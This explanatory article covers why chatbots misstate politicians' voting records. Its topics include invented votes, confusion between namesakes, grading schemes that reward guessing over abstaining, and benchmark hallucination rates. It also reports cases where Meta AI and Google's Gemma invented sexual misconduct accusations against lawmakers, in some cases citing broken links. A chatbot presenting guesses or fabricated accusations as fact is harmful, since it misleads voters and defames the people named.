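# Chatbot errors about political candidates and their voting records: invented facts, confused names and ways to check

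## What voters ask chatbots, and how a chatbot answers

General-purpose chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are computer programs that will answer questions in ordinary language on almost any subject. Some voters use them to learn about the candidates on their ballots. Many of the answers are correct, but others contain false statements about a politician, such as a description of a vote that never took place or a scandal that involved someone else.

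"How did my representative vote on this bill?" is a convenient example for explaining how a chatbot responds, because it has one right answer. When legislators vote by name, the legislature publishes each member's choice, and anyone can check the chatbot's answer against that list.

Voters often ask about voting records less directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026), a New York Times story about that year's primaries, describes Chris Johnson, a Republican voter in Atlanta who wanted to know which candidate was the most libertarian. ChatGPT gave no direct answer until Johnson told it to use the candidates' voting history. It then suggested Brad Raffensperger, a candidate for governor. Raffensperger was Georgia's secretary of state, an office with no vote on legislation, so any voting history had to come from his earlier years in the state House. Johnson was not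 sure the answer was entirely right.

Voters who spoke to NPR for *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) used chatbots to compare candidates for governor, check viral claims and research minor races with little news coverage. Voters in those minor races have little other information that would help them notice a false answer. Other voters in the story gave Claude a photograph or an upload of their whole ballot. One of them faced 61 candidates for governor of California.

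### From the question to the answer

The question about the bill leaves out the voter's district, the member's name and the bill number. "Representative" is also ambiguous, since most US states have their own house of representatives. Finn, Bell and colleagues found in *The 2026 Midterms* that generative AI tends to skew its answers to the national level, so a voter who means a state legislator may well get an answer about Congress.

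The chatbot's software can fill some of these gaps. It sends the model the question along with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and, in many products, saved notes about the user. These notes can include details such as name, employment and location, according to *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026). If the district is still missing, the chatbot should ask for it rather than assume it.

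The part of a chatbot that writes the answer is a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train the model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. At each point in the text, the training software compares the model's probabilities with the token that really came next. It then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The penalty is about 0.7 if the probability was one in two, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

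A model acquires facts as a by-product of training to predict text. A senator's home state helps to predict the next word in a sentence about her, so training tends to leave some trace of it in the model's parameters. Developers then use example answers and graded attempts by the model to turn the text predictor into an assistant that replies to questions, a stage called post-training.

Neither stage gives the model a searchable copy of its training texts. Its model memory, which is what it can produce from training alone, is uneven. The model can usually reproduce a fact that thousands of pages repeat, but often can't reproduce one member's vote on a minor bill, which may appear in only a single official table.

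The model computes probabilities for the first token of the answer. The software picks a token, usually at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the computation with the longer text. Suppose the answer has reached "Representative Holloway voted", and the model gives "for" a probability of 65% and "against" 30%. In ten separate chats, six or seven answers would report a vote for the bill and about three a vote against it. All ten would read as plain statements of fact, because the user doesn't see the percentages. Once the software has added "against", the model computes the rest of the answer from text that includes that word, so the answer may go on to explain why Holloway voted against the bill, even though she didn't.

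Many current models write out their reasoning before giving an answer. This can catch mistakes, but the model generates the reasoning token by token, just as it generates the answer.

Random drawing is one reason two voters can get different answers to the same question. Metaxa and Engler add that developers change models and system prompts, sometimes without announcing it, and that saved information about the user alters the input.

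The training text also has an end date, called the training cutoff. A model with a cutoff in January 2026 has no trace of a vote held that June, or of a member who won her seat in a special election that March. It can still produce a fluent answer about either. A later section explains why models so often guess in such cases instead of abstaining (replying "I don't know").

Chatbots usually get around the cutoff with retrieval. The chatbot sends a query to a search engine or a database, and the software gives the model the text of the results along with the voter's question. *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a May 2026 newsletter article from Anchor Change, describes the same sequence of searching, adding context and generating. The model still writes token by token, but it continues from a text that may contain the official list of votes. Its answer can be as recent as the pages it found,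 but it can also repeat their mistakes. Whether the chatbot searches depends on the product and the question. Links beside the answer usually show that it did.

The companies have arranged fixed sources for some election questions, mainly those about procedure. According to Anchor Change, whose author sits on the board of the nonprofit Democracy Works, OpenAI planned to use that organisation's data for registration, deadlines and polling places from the fall of 2026, and Anthropic directs Claude's users to Democracy Works' TurboVote service. The article calls candidate information the harder problem, and a member's vote on a bill is that kind of information.

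### Five kinds of error

A hallucination is a false statement that a chatbot presents as fact, whatever the cause. Knowing the cause helps people check an answer or prevent the next error. Five kinds recur in chatbot answers about politicians. All the names and bills in these examples are invented.

- Invention: "Representative Holloway voted against the Safe Ferries Act", when no such bill ever came to a vote.
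- Wrong person: "Martin Quillby, your candidate for county judge, paid an ethics fine in 2019", when the man who paid it was another Martin Quillby, in another state.
- Out-of-date fact: "Your representative is Carla Voss", when Voss resigned in March.
- Missing candidate: "Reyes and Tull are running for governor", when the ballot lists five people.
- Vote guessed from party: "Representative Brandt, a Democrat, voted for the bill", when Brandt was one of four Democrats who opposed it.

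The Quillby example is a case of name confusion, in which a chatbot attributes facts about one person to another with the same or a similar name. This error is hard to catch because a voter who searches for the fine will find a real news report about it. An invented bill is easier to catch because a search of the legislature's website will find nothing.

When a chatbot guesses a member's vote from their party, it is often right, because members vote with their party most of the time. A correct guess then looks the same as a fact the chatbot looked up. A chatbot can also leave the gap open. In a chat about West Virginia's Senate race that NPR printed, ChatGPT listed Senator Shelley Moore Capito's record on immigration but gave little for her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson. ChatGPT's explanation was that less detailed material about Anderson had been public, and that it would have had no evidence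 for assigning her generic Democratic positions. A model's account of its own workings is weak evidence of how it produced an answer, but leaving the gap was right.

Every sentence in a chatbot's answer can be true even if the answer leaves out a candidate. The pro-democracy nonprofit States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers for *AI and Elections* (2026) and classed such lists as incomplete, separately from factual errors, because the people on them were real candidates. An incomplete list can still mislead a voter much as a false statement would. Thania Sanchez of States United told the news site CyberScoop, for *AI is getting better at election facts*, that a voter who gets one Republican and one Democrat will assume they are the only two running. States United attributes the gaps to timing, because candidates file and withdraw continually, while the models are trained on older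 text and consult the web only periodically.

Not all studies sort errors this way. *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* (Greenwood, 2026) reports on a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, which classed faulty answers as incomplete or unclear, outdated, or inaccurate. An invented vote, a fine that belongs to someone with the same name, and a wrong guess based on the candidate's party would all count as "inaccurate", so the total does not show how many errors come from confused names.

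### How many people ask chatbots about politics

Estimates for the United States in 2026 range from 8% of adults to more than 40%, and much of the spread comes from how the questions were worded. The broadest figures are in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (June 2026). *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), by Van Green of Pew, covers the midterms alone. Anchor Change reports a poll that its author ran with the Rainey Center, a policy organisation. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) and Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) report two more polls. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked about news of government. The British figure comes from Metaxa and Engler.

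| Source | Who and when | What the question covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | "Do you ever use" an AI chatbot, for any purpose | 49% |
| Pew Research Center | Same survey | Ever using one "to search for information" | 42% of all adults |
| Van Green | 5,273 US adults, October 2026 | Using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
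| Anchor Change | US voters, May 2026 | Ever having used AI tools to learn about politics or to make a decision as a voter (the author's paraphrase) | 9% |
| Caucus AI | 1,892 registered US voters, May 2026 | How likely they were to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% very or somewhat likely |
| Verasight | 1,000 US adults, March 2026 | Reasons for "using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics" | 56% chose "never", which leaves 44% |
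| AP-NORC | 1,036 US adults, July–August 2026 | How often they get information about the government from chatbots | 11% daily |
| Metaxa and Engler | Eligible UK voters, week before the 2024 election | Using chatbots for election information | 13% |

Pew's 42% includes questions about non-political subjects such as recipes as well as questions about voting records, because the survey's list of purposes included medical advice, news and entertainment but not politics. The figure is a share of all adults, not of chatbot users as NPR reported. Among users, it is 86%.

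The 8% and 9% figures measure different things. Van Green asked about one election, three weeks away. The Rainey Center asked about a voter's whole past and combined learning about politics with deciding how to vote. Other things being equal, a question about "ever" should give a higher number. The Rainey Center's figure is only one point higher, perhaps because its poll came five months earlier, or because it sampled voters rather than all adults.

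Verasight's 44% partly reflects how the question was asked. It was worded as if everyone used chatbots for politics, and non-users had to pick the "never" option. The reasons it listed also went well beyond elections. The most common, at 24%, was checking something the respondent had seen online or heard from someone. But 63% of the same respondents were uncomfortable with the idea of using a chatbot to choose a candidate.

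The answer options in a survey can change its result. For *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, Pew asked in August 2025 how often people got news from chatbots: 2% answered often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, or 25% in all. Six months later, Pew asked a yes-or-no question about news, only of people who had already said they used chatbots, and those who answered yes made up just 13% of all adults. News use is unlikely to have fallen, since Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports a rise since 2025. More probably, people who would choose "rarely" answer "no" when the only options are yes and no.

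Differences in wording don't fully explain why poll results vary. Metaxa and Engler cite a February 2026 poll in which 39% of US voters said they were likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates or elections. Caucus AI asked nearly the same question in May and got 15%. The pollsters recruited their samples differently, which may explain part of the gap.

The British figure of 13% covers only a single week, which makes it rather high compared with Pew's 8% two years later. For the 2026 UK elections, Anchor Change puts the figure at one adult in five, but that includes AI search services as well as chatbots, so it doesn't by itself show how much chatbot use has grown.

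Van Green's survey is the best guide to voters' questions about candidates, because it also recorded what people wanted to know. Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) gives the breakdown. Of the 427 respondents who used chatbots for the midterms, 76% had looked for candidates' positions, 71% had checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 65% had asked about candidates' lives and careers. Forty percent wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. The margin of error for this group is 5.7 percentage points. Since 8% of US adults used chatbots for election information, about 5% of US adults had asked one about a candidate's life or career.

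All these surveys depend on people recognising that they have used AI. In Caucus AI's poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Google often places an AI-written summary above its results. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. A voter who searches for a representative's name and a bill may therefore read a language model's answer and still sincerely tell a pollster that she has never asked a chatbot about politics.

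## Why a chatbot answers from memory when it does not know

When a model's memory contains nothing about a vote, the chatbot could search the web or reply "I don't know", but it often states a vote anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how developers train and grade models. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a 2025 paper, reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Answers that change between attempts often mean that a model is guessing, and researchers can use this to detect guesses.

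### Facts that the training text hardly contains

Nothing else about a person predicts their birthday, so a model can reliably give the date only if it appeared in the training text. Albert Einstein's birthday appears there many times, while a local councillor's may appear once or not at all.

Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much is missing from a sample by counting the items that appear exactly once. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is then about 20%. In the same way, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear only once, about 20% of similar questions will concern people whose birthday the text never gave.

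The model will still tend to answer those questions. In its training text, a sentence that begins "She was born on" nearly always continues with a date, so the model gives dates a high probability and an admission of ignorance a low one. With 365 dates to choose from, its answer will almost always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the model can be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday questions, even if every statement in its training text were true.

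The exact result has some corrections. Let s be the share of one-offs, N the number of training examples, and E the number of possible wrong answers to each question. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is no lower than

s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and how often those statements occur in the training text. Training pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could reduce its penalty by scaling those probabilities up or down. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates, a billion training examples and a δ of zero, the floor is about 19%. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), but that version did not cover questions or the option of saying "I don't know".

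The formula gives a much lower floor for errors about a vote, because a vote has few possible answers. If a member must have voted either for or against, E is 1 and the correction 2/E is 2. The floor then falls below zero, so the formula no longer implies any errors. Another result in the same paper shows that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about half of s in this case, since half of its guesses will be right. Votes are also less arbitrary than birthdays, because a member's party predicts most of them.

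The floor matters more for the details around a vote, such as the date of a speech, the size of a donation or the reason a member gave, because these have many possible answers. A chatbot can therefore guess the vote correctly and then invent the explanation.

The floor also applies only to a model that has finished the first stage of training but has not yet gone through post-training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that gave stored answers to a fixed list of questions and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Post-training could teach a chatbot to say "I don't know" more often. They argue that it often hasn't done so because of the way developers score their models.

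### How grading rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing each answer correctly, guessing on 100 questions will earn it about 10 points and produce about 90 false statements. It will still rank above a model that always abstains, which makes no false statements but scores zero.

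Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. Developers compete on these tests, so they have a reason to prefer the version of a model that guesses.

The remedy in the paper is a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. The tester chooses a confidence level t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its average score is

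p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is greater than zero exactly when p is greater than t, so guessing improves the score only when the model's confidence is above the stated level. The penalty is 1 point for a t of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and 9 for 90%.

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about Edwin Tarrish, an invented British backbencher (a member of parliament with no post in government or in his party's leadership). The voter asks which party he belongs to, how he voted on one amendment several years ago, and on what date he spoke about it. The model's best answers have a 95%, 55% and 10% chance of being right, respectively. The table gives the average score for answering each question. Abstaining always scores zero.

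| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess pays above | His party (95%) | His vote (55%) | Date of his speech (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.95 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.90 | +0.10 | −0.80 |
| 3 | 75% | +0.80 | −0.80 | −2.60 |
| 9 | 90% | +0.50 | −3.50 | −8.00 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, the model does best by answering all three questions. With a penalty of 3, it should name the party and abstain on the other two. The question about the vote is a problem for voters because the model's answer has only a 55% chance of being right, hardly better than a coin toss, but "He voted for the amendment" looks as certain as the name of his party.

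Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would depend on the harm a wrong answer does, which varies with the question and the user. They think this harm is impractical to measure, and that stating a threshold clearly matters more than its exact value. Their account of grading is based on reasoning about incentives rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how much of the guessing in today's chatbots comes from how tests are scored.

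### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test built by the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers. Its difficult factual questions cover six fields, namely business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Politics is not one of the six, so the results are only an indirect guide to questions about candidates, but they show how differently the leading models behave when they can't recall a fact.

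The rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) for the two OpenAI models, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) for Claude, and *AA-Omniscience v1.1* for the Gemini models. The "effort" setting controls how much reasoning the model writes before it answers.

| Model | Developer | Effort | Date | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
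| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | November 2026 | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Maximum | November 2026 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | October 2026 | 4% |

The firm calculates GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% rate by dividing its wrong answers by all the questions it did not answer correctly, which include wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. If a model answered 65 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean that it answered about 21 of the remaining 35 wrongly, not 59 of the 100.

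The firm also publishes a net score, which is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon 54. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, then out of 100 questions Claude Opus 5.5 got about 65 right and 17 wrong, and Gemini 4 Carbon about 59 right and 5 wrong. Claude gave more right answers, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. A voter who doesn't check the answers would be safer with Gemini's behaviour.

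A low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a model knows a lot, since a model that never answers would score 0%. A very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the page for the test's original version.

Some models now guess less often. When the test came out in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one, and the best net score was 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By October 2026 the best score was 54, though the firm had revised the test to remove questions that had become too easy. OpenAI's hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. These fast gains, and the spread from 4% to 59% among leading models, suggest that how much a model guesses depends heavily on its developer's choices.

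Model scoring has begun to change too. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an overall index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives a 10% weight to correct answers on the AA-Omniscience test and a 5% weight to a low hallucination rate on it. If a model answers 60% of the questions correctly and abstains on the rest, one more guess would raise the combined score only if it had a better than 56% chance of being right. Other tests in the index still score answers only as pass or fail.

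Companies' own hallucination rates can differ widely from independent measurements. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for that model. Hallucination rates are comparable only when they use the same questions and the same denominator.

### When a familiar name switches off the refusal

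In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked for the mechanism that determines whether a model declines to answer. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, and identified "features", which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. They could strengthen or suppress a feature and see how the answer changed.

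The researchers began with Michael Batkin, a name the model had no information about. They first gave it an unfinished sentence about the sport he plays, outside the usual chat format, and it filled in "pickleball". When they asked the same question in a chat, it replied that it could find no definite record of him.

In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and an unfamiliar name strengthens them. "Known" features, which respond to well-known people and topics, suppress them. The basketball player Michael Jordan's name therefore turns off the refusal, and the model answers "Basketball". To test this explanation, the researchers artificially activated the "known" features in the question about Batkin. The model stopped refusing and named a sport seemingly at random, sometimes chess.

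Lindsey and colleagues relate this to earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found features for known and unknown names and showed that these features affect whether a model treats a question as one it can answer.

The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but can't recall the fact. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous one that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. Karpathy's name weakly activated the "known" features. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer about Karpathy too.

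Many legislators are probably in Karpathy's position. Their names appear often enough in news reports and on official websites for a model to recognise them, but most of their individual votes appear too rarely for it to recall. If other chatbots work like Claude 3.5 Haiku, they would be most likely to invent votes when asked about the records of moderately well-known politicians. They might decline to answer a question about a first-time candidate for a county board, which is better for the voter than an invented answer.

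Nobody has shown that the mechanism works this way for legislators, and the evidence is limited even for the model studied. The researchers had to push the features far beyond their normal strength to get clear effects. Strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The researchers also say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

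### Little-known people and rare facts

Chatbots seem to make more mistakes about people whom the training text rarely mentions. Two 2023 studies, one by Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues and the other by Alex Mallen and colleagues, found that the models of the time did worse on rarer subjects. Kandpal's group counted the training documents relevant to each question, and Mallen's group used Wikipedia page views as a measure of fame.

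*Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) found a looser link in GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The audit examined GPTKB v1.5, a collection of about 100 million statements drawn from the model, covering 6.1 million people, places and things. Four of the audit's five authors were on the team that built the collection, which cost more than $14,000. That team asked the model for facts about one subject, then about every new name in the reply, and so on.

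Ghosh and colleagues sampled 100 statements from each round of questioning and had a second language model check them against web search results. It rated 75% as true. In later rounds the subjects became more obscure, and fewer had an entry in Wikidata, a large public database, but the share rated true stayed about the same.

This result does not mean that a voter can trust answers about an obscure legislator, because GPT-4.1 chose which facts to state instead of answering a voter's question. In another part of the audit, the researchers took 100 statements that one person was married to another, where the collection lacked the reverse statement, and asked GPT-4.1 for the missing fact. It gave the right name in 9% of cases, gave no answer in 13% and hallucinated in the other 78%. These cases were hard because the model had already failed to state the fact, but a question about one vote on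 a minor bill may well be hard too.

In the audit, 27.3% of statements about politics were false, the highest share among the seven subject areas, compared with 19.3% of statements about persons. Ghosh and colleagues speculate that the model reflects the polarised way people talk about politics. The politics figure could have come from just 11 statements, 3 of them false, so the ranking is weak evidence that the model makes more errors about politics than about other subjects.

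The kinds of mistakes may be more informative. The researchers checked statements by hand until they had 50 they could not verify. In 32 of these, the subject was real but the fact attached to it was wrong. One statement named William McKinley, the US president who died in 1901, as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district.

### Two cases of invented accusations

Chatbots have also falsely accused politicians of serious misconduct. In April 2024 a reader sent the New York politics magazine City & State a screenshot from Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook Messenger. The reader had typed a state lawmaker's name and the words "sexual harassment," and the chatbot had described an incident that never happened. City & State's *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment* reports that the magazine then tried the same with more than a dozen lawmakers of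 both parties, and Meta AI invented similar allegations, along with investigations and punishments, for most of them.

Meta AI stated that one lawmaker resigned in a year when that person was not in office, and it invented a state senator named Chinedu Ochi. In two replies, it wrote that it had found no credible evidence of allegations, then described some allegations.

The wording of the request mattered a lot. When the magazine asked directly whether a lawmaker "had been accused", Meta AI often replied, correctly, that it could find no such information, and linked to sources. The invented stories never had links. A name and a phrase are not a question, so the model may have treated them more like text to continue, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with the sentence about Batkin. In news reports, an allegation usually follows when a politician's name appears next to "sexual harassment".

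Meta AI invented nothing about very prominent politicians such as Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Chuck Schumer. This fits the idea that moderately known people are most at risk, although nobody examined the model's internal features. The free version of ChatGPT did not invent allegations in the same test. Meta spokesperson Kevin McAlister told City & State that the technology was new and that the company warned users about inaccurate outputs and was continuing to improve its models.

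In the autumn of 2025, someone asked Gemma, a Google model that developers can download and build into their own products, whether US Senator Marsha Blackburn had been accused of rape. She had not, but Gemma produced a detailed story about a state trooper and a 1987 campaign for the state senate, according to the technology news site Dataconomy. Blackburn wrote to Google that there had been no such accusation, that the man did not exist, and that her campaign was in 1998. She added that the links in the answer led to error pages and unrelated articles, according to the technology site Android Authority.

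This was a direct question about a sitting US senator, so voters can't rely on careful wording or a politician's prominence to prevent errors. They also can't rely on links without opening them.

Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and said publicly that it had never intended Gemma to answer consumers' factual questions. It also replied to Senator Blackburn in writing. In her follow-up letter, described in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), she wrote that Google had called the outputs unavoidable hallucinations, inherent to all large language models. She objected that Google's main model, Gemini, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question.

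Blackburn has the better argument on this point. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucination as inevitable only before post-training, and the low guessing rates of Google's own Gemini 4 models show how far a developer can reduce it. But one good answer from Gemini doesn't prove that it never invents accusations.

Blackburn also called the episode part of a pattern of bias against conservatives in Google's products. The other evidence here cannot confirm or refute this claim because it concerns other companies' models. Meta AI's false stories involved both parties. In the GPT-4.1 audit, negative facts such as convictions were rare for both parties, at 0.0056 per Republican politician and 0.0042 per Democrat.

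Taking Gemma off AI Studio did not affect copies that developers had already downloaded. Blackburn's letter says that Google acknowledged this, and that developers had built the model into hundreds of applications, where it could still produce the same false story.

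## How shared and similar names mix up politicians

Two Republicans named Mike Rogers served in the US House of Representatives together for twelve years. One represented a Michigan district from January 2001 to January 2015 and lost the state's 2026 US Senate race to the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed. The other has represented an Alabama district since January 2003. Hal Rogers of Kentucky, also a Republican, served alongside both. A Michigan voter who asked a chatbot about Mike Rogers's voting record in the autumn of 2026 could have received an accurate description of votes cast by a different Rogers.

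House roll calls list the three by last name and state, as "Rogers (AL)", "Rogers (KY)" and "Rogers (MI)", without first names. All three are Republicans, so party doesn't distinguish them, but dates can help. The Michigan Rogers left the House in January 2015, so if a chatbot reports how he voted there on the 2017 tax bill, it has either invented the vote or taken it from his namesake in Alabama.

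A chatbot can mix up two politicians because their names are identical or similar, because they are relatives who both hold office, or because they appear in the same story. The Michigan Rogers could be confused with other politicians for any of these reasons.

| Person | Office | In common with Mike Rogers of Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Mike Rogers of Alabama | US House since 2003 | Full name, party and chamber |
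| Admiral Mike Rogers | Head of the National Security Agency, 2014–2018 | Full name, and a part in the same news about US intelligence |
| Hal Rogers of Kentucky | US House since 1981 | Surname, party and chamber |
| Bill Rogers | Michigan House, 2009–2014 | Surname, party and state (he was Mike's older brother) |
| Julie Rogers | Michigan House since 2021 | Surname and state (she is a Democrat) |

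### From a name to one person

The tokens for "Mike Rogers" are the same no matter which Mike Rogers a news story is about. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) traces confusion between namesakes to this. Models learn from strings of text, and nothing in a string identifies the person it refers to. Congress gives each member an identification number, but news stories don't include it.

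The model therefore has to learn the difference from the surrounding words. Training text with "Mike Rogers" near "Alabama" or "Armed Services Committee" tends to continue differently from text with the name near "Michigan" or "former FBI agent".

Suppose a voter asks, "How did Mike Rogers vote on the farm bill in 2013?" The model interprets the name using the other words in the question. "Vote" makes the admiral unlikely, but "2013" fits both congressmen. If the answer begins "Rogers, who represented Michigan", the rest will tend to be about him, because the model bases each new word on what it has already written. If the answer never mentions a state, the model may combine one man's vote with the other man's reasons.

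Recent models separate namesakes well when given enough context. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski built a successor to the GPTKB collection described earlier. For each new name, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the statement containing it and descriptions of up to five similar entries, and the model decided whether the name belonged to one of them. The researchers checked 100 cases in which the model had matched a name to an existing entry with the same name, and 98 were right. They also checked 100 pairs of entries that shared a name but that the model had kept apart, and all 100 pairs referred to different people, places or things.

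A chatbot that answers from memory has a harder task, because it has no written descriptions of the candidates to compare. The 98% figure may also overstate accuracy on shared names. Only about 8% of the 1.6 million entries shared a name with another, so many of the matches may have involved names that only one entry had.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a feel for how strong a clue has to be. This is only an analogy with invented numbers, and nobody has measured a model doing this sum. Suppose that another Mike Rogers is running for a county commission, and that the training text mentions him 100 times and a famous Mike Rogers 9,000 times. Without any clue, the odds are 90 to 1 against the county candidate. If the voter's question contains a phrase that is 20 times likelier in text about him, such as "county budget", his probability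 becomes

20 / (20 + 90) ≈ 18%

In about four chats out of five, the answer would still be about the famous man. A clue that is 1,000 times likelier in text about the county candidate, perhaps the name of the county together with the office, gives

1,000 / (1,000 + 90) ≈ 92%

The county candidate becomes the more probable of the two only when the clue is more than 90 times as likely for him as for the other politician. The ratios for independent clues multiply, so adding a second clue that is 50 times as likely for him would also raise his probability to 92%.

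### Identical names

Retrieval doesn't remove the problem, because a search for a name can return pages about several people. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) tested how models handle such pages. They used Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list people, places and things that share a name. For each name, they chose passages about different subjects and had a language model write a question that each passage would answer differently. The resulting 36,098 questions had an average of 2.92 correct answers each. They then gave models each question with up to five of the relevant passages.

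A complete answer gives every correct answer and says which person or thing each belongs to. A partial answer does this for only some of them. An ambiguous answer gives one without saying whose it is. A merged answer combines several as if they were about one person or thing, which the researchers consider the worst result.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Ambiguous | Merged | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
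| GPT-4 | 39% | 25% | 12% | 21% | 3% |
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 42% | 4% | 19% | 2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27% | 32% | 15% | 21% | 5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 13% | 34% | 23% | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7% | 47% | 19% | 20% | 7% |

One of the questions was when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. Llama 2 7B merged them into one senator who served in 1929 and 1930 "and again" from 1829. GPT-3.5 gave only Felix Grundy's dates and didn't mention that there were two senators. GPT-4 named both men and gave the right dates for each.

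The models handled single passages fairly well. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4 only one passage, it scored 0.82 out of 1 for giving the right answer with the right name, compared with 0.47 when it saw passages about several namesakes. Showing GPT-4 two worked examples of complete answers raised its share of complete answers from 39% to 59% and cut merged answers from 21% to 13%. A developer's instructions can therefore greatly affect how well a chatbot handles shared names.

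A merged answer is hard to catch because each statement in it may be true of somebody. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names, each shared by several people with Wikipedia pages, and asked five models to write a biography for each name from five retrieved passages. One biography described John Hemming, a British explorer born in 1935, but gave him the Oxford physics degree of a former member of parliament with the same name.

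FActScore, an existing measure of accuracy, splits a text into short statements and calculates the share that a source such as Wikipedia supports. The Hemming biography scored 100%. Chiang and Lee's version, D-FActScore, first groups the statements that a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the real person who best fits each group and counts a statement as correct only if it is true of that person. The biography scored 71% on this measure.

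Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models. For Llama 2 13B, 94.8% of the statements were true of someone with the name, but only 78.4% were true of the person the text seemed to describe. For Tulu 2, another open model, the figures were 91.9% and 83.2%, and for the March 2023 version of ChatGPT they were 98.3% and 92.1%. ChatGPT did better because it usually wrote a separate biography for each person. Llama 2 13B nearly always wrote just one, although its text contained details about 1.7 people on average.

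A fact-checker who checks a chatbot's answer about Mike Rogers one sentence at a time can make the same mistake as FActScore. Search can also bring up the wrong photograph of a candidate, which the section on web search covers.

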